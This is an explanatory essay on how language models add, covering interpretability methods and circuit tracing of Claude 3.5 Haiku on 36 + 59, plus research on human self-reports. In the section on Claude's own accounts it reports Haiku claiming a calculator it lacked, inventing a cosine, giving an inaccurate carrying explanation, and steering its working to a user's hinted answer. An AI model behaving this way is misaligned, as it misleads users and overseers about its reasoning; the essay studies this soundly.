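# How language models add by breaking numbers into parts, and whether that counts as computing

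## Background: how a language model takes in a sum, and what computing it could mean

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of it. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers until its predictions fit a large body of written text, and no programmer adds a routine for arithmetic. Most such models still answer small sums correctly. Given "36+59=", they produce "95" without writing out any steps in between.

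How language models add is a standard subject in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the internal workings of neural networks. Researchers have found that models often reach a sum without using anything like the written method that schools teach. Different parts of the network work out partial facts about the answer, such as its rough size and its last digit, which together pick out one number. People disagree about whether the model is computing the sum by an unfamiliar method or only reproducing the answers of people who computed it. Deciding between these views requires some idea of what happens between "36+59=" and "95", and of what would count as evidence for either one.

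The school procedure is the obvious thing to compare a model with. The column method puts one number under the other and works from right to left. For 36 + 59:

1. Add the units: 6 + 9 = 15. Write 5 and carry 1 to the next column.
2. Add the tens and the carry: 3 + 5 + 1 = 9. Write 9.

That gives 95. The method needs only the hundred single-digit sums and somewhere to keep the carry, and it works for numbers of any length.

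### From text to a score for every answer

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary, and models differ in how they split numbers into tokens. In Meta's Llama 3 8B, one of the models analyzed in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024), every whole number from 0 to 1,000 is a single token, so "36+59=" becomes four tokens: "36", "+", "59" and "=". Google's Gemma 2 9B, one of the models tested in *Modular Arithmetic* (Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2025), splits numbers into single digits, so the same text becomes six tokens.

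The tokens then go through one forward pass, a single run through all the model's layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gave a widely used description of this pass in a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. Each token first becomes a list of numbers, with hundreds of entries in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. This list is the start of the residual stream at that token's position. Each layer takes the stream as input and adds its output to it, so at any depth the stream is the original list plus everything the layers have added so far. Information stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it.

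A layer has two parts, attention and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. Without it, the stream at "=" would contain nothing about 36 or 59. The MLP transforms the stream at each position separately. Each of its thousands of neurons calculates one number from the stream, called its activation, and adds a fixed list of numbers to the stream in proportion to that activation. If the activations are a₁, a₂, … and the fixed lists are v₁, v₂, …, the MLP adds a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … to the stream. A neuron that is active only for sums between 90 and 99 could therefore favour all ten of those answers at once.

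After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's score, the more probable it is as the next token. In "36+59=", the final position is the "=" sign, and if the model adds correctly, "95" gets the highest score.

Nikankin and colleagues traced the route in Llama 3 8B. A few attention heads (the separate units that make up attention) copy information about the two numbers and the operator to the "=" position. From layer 16 of 32 onwards, the MLPs build up the answer's score there. *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models* (2023) had already reported that attention carries the numbers to the last token and MLPs produce the result. *All for One* (2025) found more specifically that when a model answers directly, the calculation that matters happens late and only at the last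 token, which receives the necessary information from the other tokens in a few middle layers.

### Why the first digit is the hard one

Carries in addition move from right to left, but a model that writes digit by digit produces the leftmost digit first. To answer 36 + 59, it has to begin with a 9, although 3 + 5 is 8. The extra 1 is carried from the units column, whose digit the model has not written yet.

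Longer numbers make this worse. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) gives the example 555 + 448 = 1003. The units make 13, and their carry lifts the tens from 9 to 10, which in turn lifts the hundreds from 9 to 10. If the second number were 444, nothing would carry and the answer would be 999, so the first digit of the answer depends on the units. The model has to work out all these carries in a single forward pass, before it produces any digit of the answer.

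Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, stated the difficulty as two lemmas. An algorithm that outputs a sum from its leading digit down must have access to every digit of both numbers before it outputs anything, while one that starts from the units needs only two digits and a carry at each step. They then trained transformers of 10.6 million parameters, tiny by current standards, on sums of up to three digits. With the answers in normal order, accuracy levelled off at slightly over 85%, even with 10,000 examples. With the digits of the answers reversed, the model went from failure to near-perfect addition at around 2,500 examples. Reversal helps because the model can use the digits it has already written. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) compares the most recent digit to a built-in scratchpad, from which the model can recover the current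 carry.

A model with a single token for 95 doesn't have to output the first digit before the second, but it still has to account for any carry because it outputs the whole answer at once.

A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps can follow one another inside it. A model can get around this limit by writing out its working. If it writes "6 + 9 = 15, carry 1", the carry is in the text, and every later forward pass takes it in as input. Lee and colleagues' small transformers learned three-digit addition perfectly from about 2,000 examples with brief working, and from 1,000 with detailed working. Written working also records a procedure, though the network may not have obtained each line in the way the text describes. When a model answers at once, whatever produced the answer took place in the layers and left no written record, so the argument about whether models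 compute or imitate mostly concerns such answers.

### Function, procedure and realisation

"Does the model compute the sum?" combines several questions. David Marr, who studied vision in brains and machines, separated them in 1982 using the example of a cash register, which *Marr's Levels of Analysis*, a page of University of Edinburgh course notes, summarises. The first question is which function the register has, meaning which answer is right for each pair of numbers. The theory of addition determines this through rules such as that adding zero changes nothing and that the order of the numbers does not matter. The second is what procedure the register uses to get the answers. Marr's register adds column by column, starting with the lowest digits. The third is how the procedure is physically realised, which in the register is with wires and transistors.

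A child adding with a pencil shares the register's function and procedure but differs in the realisation. Someone who uses a mental shortcut, working out 36 + 60 and taking away 1, shares only the function. Many algorithms can solve the same task, so success at the task doesn't show which one was used. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a common motive for looking inside networks. A list of correct sums is evidence about a model's function, at least over the range of the list, but it is little evidence about the procedure. Philosophers' accounts of computation differ on how much the procedure matters.

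### Three ways to be right

Nikankin and colleagues distinguished three explanations for how a model could reliably answer sums correctly. These explanations lead to different predictions about sums that were absent from the training text.

- The model stored whole sums. Its training text contained "36+59=95", and the network keeps that as an entry in a lookup table, a store of ready-made answers indexed by their inputs. It should then do well on sums it was trained on and badly on all others. Storage is quite feasible for small numbers, since there are only 10,000 ordered pairs below 100. Below 1,000 there are a million, and every further digit multiplies the total by a hundred.
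- The model runs one general procedure, such as the column method. New sums should then be no harder than old ones, and longer numbers should work too, at least until the carries outrun the layers. Mistakes should look like slips in the procedure. Forgetting the carry in 36 + 59 gives 85.
- The model combines partial rules, or heuristics, each of which favours some answers without settling on one. If one rule favours everything from 90 to 99 and another favours everything that ends in 5, then 95 is the only number with both behind it. New sums should come out right wherever enough rules overlap and go wrong where the rules run thin. The wrong answers should still satisfy some of the rules: here 94 fits the first and 85 fits the second.

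Note that 85 appears twice. A single mistake rarely tells the explanations apart, and it takes a pattern over many sums to do so.

The explanations also overlap more than the list suggests. The column method includes a lookup table, because a schoolchild remembers that 6 + 9 makes 15 and doesn't work it out each time. And a set of partial rules that covered every case and always left exactly one possible answer would be hard to tell from a procedure. In practice, the explanations differ in the size of the stored pieces and in how far beyond the training examples combining them still works.

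Behaviour alone can sometimes show that a model isn't just recalling stored sums. Lee and colleagues left 500 randomly chosen numbers, about half of all those with up to three digits, out of the training sums. The model that wrote its answers in reverse still got practically every sum with those numbers right, so it cannot have been retrieving whole sums. But models did badly on numbers of a length missing from their training, which is not how the column method fails. Lee and colleagues concluded that the models had learned a mapping tied to the trained lengths, which is more than memorising but less than a flexible algorithm. That mapping could be a procedure with limited reach or a good collection of partial rules, and finding out which requires examining the network's internal workings.

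### Finding information and testing whether the model uses it

Researchers look inside the model for features, which are patterns of internal activity that stand for some property, such as "the sum ends in 5". A feature may involve one neuron or many. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), defines a feature as activity that must both predict the property and causally affect what the model does about it, though meeting one condition does not guarantee meeting the other.

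Probing tests whether a property can be predicted from the model's activity. The researcher runs the model on many sums, records the activity at one layer and position, and trains a separate small classifier, the probe, to predict the property from those recordings. The researcher then measures how well the probe does on new sums. Nikankin and colleagues trained probes to pick the correct answer out of 1,000 candidates. In Llama 3 8B, these probes succeeded only at the final position, from layer 16 onwards.

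A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. As Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers*, the probe is separate from the model, so its score doesn't depend on what the later layers do. The information may be left over from earlier processing and have no further effect. Belinkov describes an experiment in which the training data made a property useless for a model's task, yet a probe could still learn to predict that property from the model's activity. The probe may also compute the sum itself. Once attention has brought both 36 and 59 to the "=" position, a probe complex enough to add could produce 95 from them whether or not the model ever does. Researchers therefore prefer very simple probes and compare them with probes trained on random labels, which can succeed only by memorising.

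To test whether a model uses some internal activity, researchers change it and watch the output. Patching does this by swapping in activity from another prompt. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes running the model on a source prompt, saving its internal activity, then running it on a second prompt while overwriting a chosen part with the saved values. Baeumel and colleagues used 261 + 512 as the source and 347 + 231, whose answer is 578, as the second prompt. They overwrote only the MLP neurons that they had linked to the units digit. The model's answer became 573, with the 3 from the source's 773 and the other digits unchanged. Earlier probing had found separate digits inside models, and this result is evidence that the answer depends on them. The evidence is not overwhelming. Over 200 pairs of additions in Llama 3 8B, the swap gave exactly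 the intended answer 51% of the time for units and 33% for tens. These pairs also avoided carries, where computing each column independently should fail.

What a patch shows also depends on its direction. Putting activity from a correct run into a spoiled one shows which parts are sufficient to restore the answer, while putting spoiled activity into a correct run shows which are necessary to keep it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other.

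Ablation removes activity instead of swapping it, by setting it to zero or to its average over many prompts. It is less precise than patching. A patch from 36 + 51 into 36 + 59 changes only what depends on the last digit of the second number, while an ablation removes all the information the part carried, possibly including the fact that the text is a sum. Researchers can also ablate everything except the parts they are studying. Nikankin and colleagues did this in Llama 3 8B, setting everything outside their chosen parts to its average, and by their measure the remainder kept 96% of the model's performance on the four basic operations. If a model still answers correctly after an ablation, the removed part may normally contribute to the answer, because other parts can compensate for its loss. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which other components compensated for about 70% of the lost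 effect.

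## Claude 3.5 Haiku adding 36 and 59

Researchers using probes and patches must first guess what happens inside a model, then test the guess. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a method for tracing a model's steps without such a guess. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model. Both papers include 36 + 59 as a worked example.

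### A substitute model and a graph of its steps

Individual neurons in a large model are hard to interpret because one neuron often has several unrelated functions. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the output of Haiku's MLPs using 30 million features. Training also penalised having many features active at once, so only about 235 are active at a typical token, and many of them stand for something a person can name.

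This kind of feature works much like a neuron and is active only if its input passes a threshold. Unlike a neuron, it can contribute to the MLP output of every later layer as well as its own. One feature can therefore replace a chain of neurons that repeat the same information from layer to layer.

Replacing the MLPs with the features gives the replacement model. It is an approximation, with a reconstruction error of about 22% for Haiku, so the researchers correct it for each prompt. They add back whatever the features missed as "error nodes", which affect the answer but have no interpretation. They also copy the attention patterns, which determine how much each position takes from each earlier one, from Haiku's own run. The corrected model gives exactly Haiku's output on that prompt, though it may compute it differently.

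An attribution graph is a diagram of the corrected model's steps on a single prompt. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the candidate answers. An arrow from feature s to feature t has the weight

A = (activation of s) × (strength of the connection from s to t).

With attention fixed, the weights on the arrows into a feature sum to its input before the threshold. A researcher can start at "95", see which features raised its score, see what activated those features, and continue back to "36" and "59". The full graph can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt, so an automatic step removes the nodes with little influence on the answer. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and loses 20% of the explained behaviour. The researchers then group similar features by hand and label the groups.

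### One feature across 10,000 sums

The usual way to label a feature is to read passages of text in which it is active and look for what they share. Addition allows something much more exact. Ameisen and colleagues ran Haiku on "calc: a+b=" for every a and b from 0 to 99, which makes 10,000 sums, and Haiku got all of them right. For each feature they recorded the activity at the "=" sign and drew it on a grid, with a along one side and b along the other. They call this an operand plot, and the shape on the grid shows what the feature is sensitive to:

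- A horizontal or vertical stripe means that only one of the two numbers matters, as in "add something near 57".
- A diagonal line means that the total matters, because all the pairs with the same total lie on one diagonal.
- Separate points mean that a particular combination of the two numbers matters.

A pattern that repeats every ten cells depends on last digits, and a smeared pattern depends on rough size.

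One feature is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. If it responds to exactly those pairs, it marks 200 of the 10,000 cells, in a regular grid of points. A feature for "the sum ends in 5" would mark 1,000 cells, in diagonal lines. The two features are easy to confuse from passages of text alone, since a 5 tends to come next in both cases. Ameisen and colleagues made this mistake before they had the plots, and they add that labels for vaguer subjects than arithmetic must be much less reliable.

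### The two pathways

Early features at the tokens "36" and "59" represent each number, its last digit and its approximate size. Attention moves this information to the "=" sign, where the model does most of the computation along two parallel pathways.

The rough pathway starts with a feature for "add something near 57". This helps activate "something near 36 plus something near 60", which in turn activates "the sum is near 92". The last-digit pathway goes from "add something ending in 9" to "something ending in 6 plus something ending in 9", and then to "the sum ends in 5". Both pathways feed into a feature for sums ending in 95, which leads to the answer "95". Ameisen and colleagues split the rough pathway into a moderately precise path and a coarser one, which includes a feature for "near 40 plus near 50".

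The number 59 appears as "near 57" and 95 as "near 92" because these labels describe roughly where on the grid a feature is active. They aren't numbers that the model has worked out and stored.

The middle step of each pathway is an entry in a lookup table. Ameisen and colleagues explain why the network needs this step. A feature sums contributions from the first and second numbers and is active if the total reaches a threshold. Suppose a single feature for "ends in 5" took its input directly from the two last digits. It would have to be active for both 6 + 9 and 7 + 8, so the contributions of those four digits would add up to at least twice the threshold. But 6 + 8 and 7 + 9 use the same four contributions, so at least one of those pairs would also activate the feature, even though their sums end in 4 and 6. The network therefore can't detect "ends in 5" in one step. It first needs separate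 features for 6 + 9, 7 + 8 and so on, which a later feature can combine.

The column method also has a table entry for 6 + 9, but it then needs a carry. The labelled graph for 36 + 59 contains no carrying step. The rough pathway estimates the size of the whole sum, so whatever the units contribute is already part of the estimate. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language summary of the two papers, contrasts this result with two things one might have expected, a huge memorised table of sums and the longhand method from school. (When asked, Haiku said that it had carried the 1.)

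### How wrong the rough estimate can be

The calculation below is meant to explain why "near 92" and "ends in 5" give 95 rather than 85 or 105. It is an inference from the labelled graph, and neither paper reports it.

Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart. If the answer is the one closest to the rough estimate, then an estimate of 92 gives 95, which is 3 away, rather than 85, which is 7 away. The last digit can correct any error smaller than 5 in either direction. An error of exactly 5 leaves a tie, and an error between 5 and 15 makes the answer wrong by ten.

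| Rough estimate | Error | Nearest number ending in 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 92 | 3 too low | 95 |
| 96 | 1 too high | 95 |
| 90 | 5 too low | tie between 85 and 95 |
| 89 | 6 too low | 85 |
| 101 | 6 too high | 105 |

So a rough estimate of 89 would produce 85, the same answer as forgetting the carry in the column method.

The estimate must be fairly accurate for this to work. Rounding both numbers to the nearest ten gives 40 + 60 = 100, which is equally close to 95 and 105. Rounding only 59 gives 36 + 60 = 96, which is clearly closer to 95. This may be why the graph includes narrower features such as "near 36 plus near 60" alongside the coarse ones.

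This reconstruction, in which the model rounds a single estimate to the nearest suitable number, is neater than what the methods paper describes. Ameisen and colleagues found size features with ranges from 2 to 50 wide, and they describe the pathways as reinforcing each other where they agree. But adding up scores can have the same effect as choosing the nearest suitable number. Suppose the rough pathway gives each candidate 10 points minus its distance from 92, and the last-digit pathway gives 6 points to every number ending in 5. Then 95 gets 7 + 6 = 13, while 92 gets 10 and 85 gets 3 + 6 = 9. If the rough pathway peaks at 89 instead, 85 wins with 12 points to 95's 10. These point values are invented, and the real ones are surely messier.

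In the methods paper, Ameisen and colleagues also looked at the fixed connections between features, which are the same for every prompt. They found that the 6-and-9 feature also feeds features for sums ending in 15, 25, 35 and so on. They think these probably become active when the matching size features are active as well. This supports the idea that the last digit leaves a set of candidates ten apart and the rough size determines which one is correct.

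A smaller research model with 18 layers has similar but less precise addition features. It got 98.6% of the same sums right, against Haiku's 100%, and Ameisen and colleagues suggest that the imprecision may explain its lower accuracy. If the error-window account is right, many of the roughly 140 wrong answers should be off by exactly ten, which would be easy to check.

### Suppressing one pathway at a time

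Because the graph comes from a substitute model, Ameisen and colleagues tested it by intervening in Haiku itself. They pushed groups of features to negative values, a stronger change than setting them to zero, and observed how the other features and the answer changed.

Suppressing the features for either number's last digit shut down the whole last-digit pathway and left the approximate-size pathway mostly intact. Suppressing the features for approximate size did the reverse. This is good evidence that the pathways are separate, but it is weaker than it seems, because with attention held fixed, the method almost guarantees the effect on the very next features in the graph. The effects on later features, and especially on the model's answer, are a better test.

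With the 6 of 36 suppressed, Haiku confidently answered 98. The tens digit was still correct, and the 8 is what one would get from adding 9 to itself. Suppressing the 9 of 59 gave 91, though by the same logic it should have given 92, from 6 + 6. Ameisen and colleagues rightly warn against reading much into the exact digits. It is safer to conclude that both answers stayed in the nineties while the last digit changed.

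Suppressing the 6-and-9 lookup feature spread the model's prediction over a range of about five numbers. If that range reflects the rough pathway's own precision, then the pathway is precise enough on this sum for the last digit to determine the answer, because any ten consecutive numbers include only one that ends in 5. This is also an inference, and it assumes that the suppression removed most of the last-digit information.

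### The same feature in tables and citations

Lindsey and colleagues found that the 6-and-9 feature was also active in ordinary text with no plus sign. A network that had simply stored "36+59=95" would probably use that entry only for that sum.

One was a badly scanned table of astronomical measurements. Each earlier measurement had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, and the current one had started at minute 6. The feature was active where the model had to predict the ending minute, 45. Another was a table of business costs that rose by nearly $9,000 a month. The feature was active before the entry $35,820, just after the point where a reader would need to add about 9 thousand to 26 thousand.

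Lindsey and colleagues examined the third case, academic citations, most closely. The text gives the journal *Polymer*, volume 36, page 837, and the first digit of the year, "1". The model has to supply "995". *Polymer* began in 1960, so with one volume a year, volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995, and the last two digits are again the sum of 36 and 59. The attribution graph contains five features that also appear in the plain sum, including "6 plus 9" and "near 36 plus near 60". They combine with features for journals founded around 1960 and for journals founded in a year ending in 0.

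Haiku normally gives "995", which completes the year 1995, a probability of 98.6%. When the researchers suppressed the 6-and-9 feature, the top answer became "997" at 54.8%, followed by "993" at 22.2%. Both answers still place the article in the 1990s, but in the wrong year. When the researchers replaced the 6-and-9 feature with the one for 9 and 9, the top answer became "998" at 66.6%, which matches the last digit of 9 + 9 = 18. "995" kept 18.2%, so some of the original information still affected the output.

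In the citation case, exchanging one single-digit addition for another changed the year by the corresponding amount. This is strong evidence that Haiku was not retrieving the year as a stored fact, even though it may well have seen this citation, or others from the same volume, during training. Recall still plays a part, since the model must have learned the founding date of *Polymer* and the last digit of 6 + 9. Reuse shows that the stored pieces are small and that the network can combine them in new settings. Whether looking up and combining such pieces counts as computing is a separate and partly philosophical question.

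The model also has to recognise that it should add, and which numbers, since the citation contains no instruction to add the volume number to the year before the journal was founded. Lindsey and colleagues do not establish how it does this.

### When 9 is only a step

In all these cases the sum is the answer. Lindsey and colleagues also looked at a line of code, "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", which Haiku correctly completes with 27. Here the sum, 9, is an intermediate step that the model needs but mustn't output.

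The graph contains a lookup feature for 4 + 5 and another for 3 × 9. The 4 + 5 feature raises the score of "9" as an answer, which is wrong here, but it also feeds the features that multiply 9 by 3. Another group of features is active for expressions in which something multiplies a sum. These features help activate both lookup features and a feature that marks 9 as an intermediate result. The intermediate-result feature slightly lowers the score of "9", but most of the suppression comes from error nodes, so the graph doesn't really explain why the model doesn't answer "9".

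If the graph is right, the model uses the output of one table entry as the input to another within a single forward pass, which is more than retrieving the answer to a familiar question. The evidence is weaker than for the citation because it comes from the graph and not from a swap that changed the answer, and Lindsey and colleagues call it only suggestive.

### Limits of circuit tracing

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are the successes, and even those graphs cover a small fraction of what the model does. The clear graph for 36 + 59 is therefore evidence that this mechanism exists in Haiku, but much weaker evidence that most of Haiku's behaviour can be explained so neatly.

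How closely the substitute matches the original also matters. Ameisen and colleagues changed activity in both the 18-layer model and its substitute and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is identical. The differences then grew considerably from layer to layer. Long chains of arrows are therefore less trustworthy than short ones, and the main evidence is how interventions on the real model change its answers.

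In an outside test, circuit tracing found relevant parts of a known mechanism without quite recovering it. Goodfire, an interpretability company, describes the test in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*. GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, had to complete sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. Earlier researchers had already identified neurons that favour years after the starting date. Goodfire found interpretable features for large numbers and later dates, but the most influential one favoured large numbers almost regardless of the starting year. For example, it could favour 62 even when the starting year ended in 90.

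The graphs also don't explain attention. They show which information attention moved to the "=" sign, but not why it was moved. For some tasks, this leaves out the interesting part. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question, where the graph traces the answer "B" to a feature for the correct option but doesn't show how the model determined which option was correct. The omission is probably less serious for 36 + 59, where the numbers are in the prompt and the difficulty lies in combining them. A later update in the Transformer Circuits Thread, the series in which both papers appeared, introduced a way to break down attention too.

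Haiku may also be recalling the whole sum in a way the analysis doesn't show. The labelled graph has no feature for the specific pair 36 and 59 at the "=" sign, but error nodes could hide one. The study of connections across all 10,000 sums can't settle this either, because Ameisen and colleagues kept only features that were active on at least ten of the sums, which would exclude any feature specific to one sum. The interventions show that the two pathways affect the answer, but Haiku could still be using some recall as well.

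One sum of two-digit numbers also cannot show how well the method works for larger numbers. Knowing the last digit corrects errors smaller than 5 in the rough estimate, regardless of the sum's size. The estimate can therefore be off by about 5% for a sum of 95, but by only 0.05% for a sum of 9,500. A model that used only these two pathways would need more precise estimates as the numbers grew, and would start to make mistakes of exactly ten. To add long numbers reliably, it would need something more, such as exact information about other digits or a way of handling carries. The graph for 36 + 59 cannot show whether Haiku has such a mechanism.

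## What Claude says about its own arithmetic

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku what 36 + 59 was, telling it to answer in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got that, Haiku replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens, 3 + 5 + 1, to make 9. This describes the column method, whereas the attribution graph showed Haiku combining the sum's rough size with its last digit.

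The mismatch would prove little if Haiku added one way after "calc: 36+59=" and another way in conversation. The researchers therefore made a second graph for the conversation, tracing back from Haiku's answer of "95". This graph contained the same input, lookup-table and sum features as the graph for the bare prompt.

Part of the reply fits the graph, which includes the fact that 6 and 9 make a number ending in 5. The carry and the step of adding 3, 5 and 1 don't fit.

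Lindsey and colleagues think Haiku learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. It learned to explain sums by predicting explanations written by people, who describe carrying. No text describes how a network gets from "36+59=" to "95", so training adjusted the network until some method gave the right answers, and that method didn't have to match the explanation. This account is plausible, but Anthropic says only that the mismatch may reflect it, and the researchers traced how Haiku produced "95", not how it produced the explanation. A fairly direct test would be to change Haiku's method without changing its answer. If the account is right, Haiku should still describe carrying.

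The question was also ambiguous, because people who are asked how they got 95 often respond by showing that 95 is correct, as the column method does.

### Whether Haiku carried after all

A labelled graph leaves things out, so Haiku could have a carry that the graph missed. Researchers have found signs of carries in other models. For example, *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) reports that simple probes could read carries, sums and individual digits from activity at various depths in LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, a version of Llama 3 trained to follow instructions. The model may not use these values, however.

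*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, shows how a search for carries can mislead. It tested whether language models add the units, set a separate "carry the one" variable and then add that variable to the tens. The test swapped internal activity between sums with a carry and sums without one. At first the swaps seemed to locate the carry at the last token, in the middle layers.

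But in these pairs, the carry always went together with the tens digit of the answer. With 36 + 59 = 95 and 36 + 51 = 87, for example, moving activity from the second sum into the first might turn the 9 into an 8 whether the activity represented "no carry" or "the tens digit is 8". When the researchers used random pairs, in which the carry was independent of the output, the effect vanished completely. A probe that seems to detect a carry may therefore be detecting the tens digit of the answer. These results don't rule out a carry in Haiku, but its reply still most likely described a step that didn't happen.

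### A square root and two cosines

Haiku gave its explanation after its answer, so the explanation couldn't have influenced the answer, whereas working that a model writes out beforehand can. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) split the text of 202 written-out additions of four- and six-digit numbers into 5,598 fragments. In 405 of them the model recorded a digit of the answer, with any new carry, and in 195 it explicitly added a carry from an earlier column, as in "5 + 1 (carry) = 6". Even so, the model may not have obtained a written line in the way the line describes.

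Lindsey and colleagues traced such lines in three problems. The first needed the square root of 0.64. The graph contained the step that the written working implied, taking the square root of 64, so in this problem the working was faithful to the model's internal computation.

The second problem needed the cosine of 23,423, which Haiku can't work out directly. Haiku gave a number and wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had no access to one. The graph showed no sign of a calculation and suggested that Haiku had guessed. Lindsey and colleagues call this bullshitting, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of making something up without regard for whether it is true.

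In the third problem, Haiku had to find the same cosine and multiply it by 5, but the user claimed to have worked out by hand that the answer was 4. Haiku gave the cosine as 0.8, which makes 4 when multiplied by 5. In the graph, the "4" of the hint and the "5" of the coming multiplication activated features for dividing by 5 and for 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8, which raised the score of "8" as the next digit. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved Haiku's response away from 0.8.

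The researchers then changed the number in the hint. In the cosine problem, Haiku's working consistently ended at whatever answer the user had suggested. In the square-root problem, Haiku always gave the square root of 64 as 8 and reached the correct result, despite some second-guessing.

The 0.8 alone doesn't show whether Haiku computed it. In radians, the cosine of 23,423 is about 0.755, which rounds to 0.8, so a reader who checked the line with a calculator might well have concluded that Haiku had worked it out.

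Haiku did a real calculation when it divided 4 by 5, but it presented the result as the cosine of 23,423. The cosine calculation was an imitation because the answer depended on the hint instead of on 23,423. The same test can be applied to 36 + 59. Suppressing the features for the 6 or the 9 changed the last digit of the answer, as expected if the model is adding the numbers.

The unaided guess is harder to classify, because the only evidence for it is that the graph showed no calculation. Lindsey and colleagues accept that Haiku may have done work they couldn't see. For instance, it might have favoured certain digits because cosines of random angles tend to lie close to 1 or −1. About 29% of them are above 0.9 or below −0.9, compared with 10% if they were spread evenly. A guess informed by this would be better than a random one, but it still wouldn't use the number 23,423.

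The researchers also chose these problems with a clear idea of what they would find, so the results don't show how well the method would detect false working that nobody suspected. The graphs don't show why Haiku relied on the hint, because they don't trace the causes of attention.

### From a wrong account to no calculation

Haiku's talk of carrying is probably imitation, but that doesn't mean its arithmetic is imitation too, as comparing the four cases shows.

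| Problem | Haiku's written account | What the graph showed |
|---|---|---|
| 36 + 59 | Added the ones, carried the 1, added the tens | Rough size combined with last digit |
| Square root of 0.64 | Took the square root | Square root of 64 |
| Cosine of 23,423 | Used a calculator | No calculation found |
| Same cosine, with a hint | Worked out the cosine | Divided the hinted 4 by 5 |

Haiku gave wrong accounts of both the sum and the unaided cosine, but it had a working method for the sum and apparently none for the cosine. If it had written that it guessed the cosine, its account would have been accurate, but it still would not have calculated the answer. A pocket calculator does calculate, though it gives no account of its method.

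To conclude from Haiku's wrong account of its arithmetic that it doesn't calculate, we have to assume that anything that can compute a sum can also say how. Teachers assume something like this when they suspect a pupil who can't explain an answer of copying it. Their suspicion is reasonable because pupils usually learn to do sums and to explain them in the same lessons. If Lindsey and colleagues are right, Haiku learned the two skills separately, which explains why its account is wrong and also means that the wrong account is little evidence that it doesn't calculate.

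An accurate explanation wouldn't have shown that Haiku was computing either. A model that had stored every two-digit sum and a model that did carry could both learn from the same training text to write that they carried the 1. Such an explanation is therefore poor evidence for or against computing, and anyone who took Haiku's as a sign that it was using the school method would have been misled.

### How well people report their own arithmetic

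The premise also fails for people, at least when they calculate quickly. *From Unconscious to Conscious Insights* (Siegler, 2006) describes an experiment that Siegler and Stern ran with German second graders. The children solved problems of the form A + B − B, such as 18 + 24 − 24, where the shortcut is to answer with the first number. The researchers followed 31 children who hadn't used the shortcut in the first of eight weekly sessions, and asked them after each problem how they had solved it.

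Some children answered within 4 seconds, too fast to have added and subtracted, and showed no outward sign of calculating, but said they had calculated. The researchers classed these answers as unconscious use of the shortcut. Almost 90% of the children used the shortcut unconsciously before they first reported using it. Their average time dropped abruptly, from 12 seconds on the three problems before a child's first unconscious use to under 3 seconds on the problem where it occurred.

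Like Haiku, these children reported a standard calculation that they had apparently not done. Some may have noticed the shortcut and given the explanation they thought the adult wanted. Either way, their reports didn't reliably describe their method. The children did report the shortcut later, usually after using it several times in a row without mentioning it.

Research on adults has raised similar doubts. In *Retrieval or nonretrieval strategies in mental arithmetic?*, Thevenot, Fanget and Fayol describe three concerns that Kirk and Ashcraft raised in 2001 about asking people how they solved a problem. The reports may be inaccurate, because people have no access to automatic processes such as remembering that 6 + 9 is 15. Having to report may change how people solve the problem. The instructions may also suggest which answer the experimenter hopes for.

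Thevenot and colleagues proposed a test that doesn't ask people about their method. Working out a sum means breaking up its numbers, which should make them harder to recognise afterwards than recalling a stored answer would. Their 57 students recognised two-digit numbers 80–85% of the time after adding them, against 97% after comparing them with a third number. For sums with totals below 10, there was no reliable difference.

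Thevenot, Castel and colleagues (2010), in *Mental subtraction in high- and lower skilled arithmetic problem solvers*, compared this test with verbal reports. The recognition test indicated that skilled adults recalled the answers to subtractions from numbers between 11 and 18, while less skilled adults had to work them out. Verbal reports did not show this difference. The test also has critics, and *Identifying strategies in arithmetic with the operand recognition paradigm* (2015) examines whether it partly measures how much switching between tasks impairs performance.

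Other results give more support to self-reports. *Standardized Assessment of Strategy Use and Working Memory* (2008) compared how 59 second and third graders said they solved simple additions with what observers reported. Agreement was 0.948 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. But observers can't see a child remembering an answer the way they can see one counting on fingers, so the child and the observer could agree and both be wrong. In *Individual strategy ratings improve the control for task difficulty effects*, adults' ratings of their own strategies predicted their performance better than any other measure, though the paper warns that instructions can bias such ratings.

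People seem to report their mental steps most reliably when those steps are slow and attended to one at a time, and least reliably when they are fast. Adding 36 and 59 in the head usually involves slow steps, so a person who reports carrying the 1 is probably right, and most adults would not make Haiku's mistake about this sum. A closer human comparison is remembering a single fact, which people also do at once and without visible steps.

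### Training models to report on themselves

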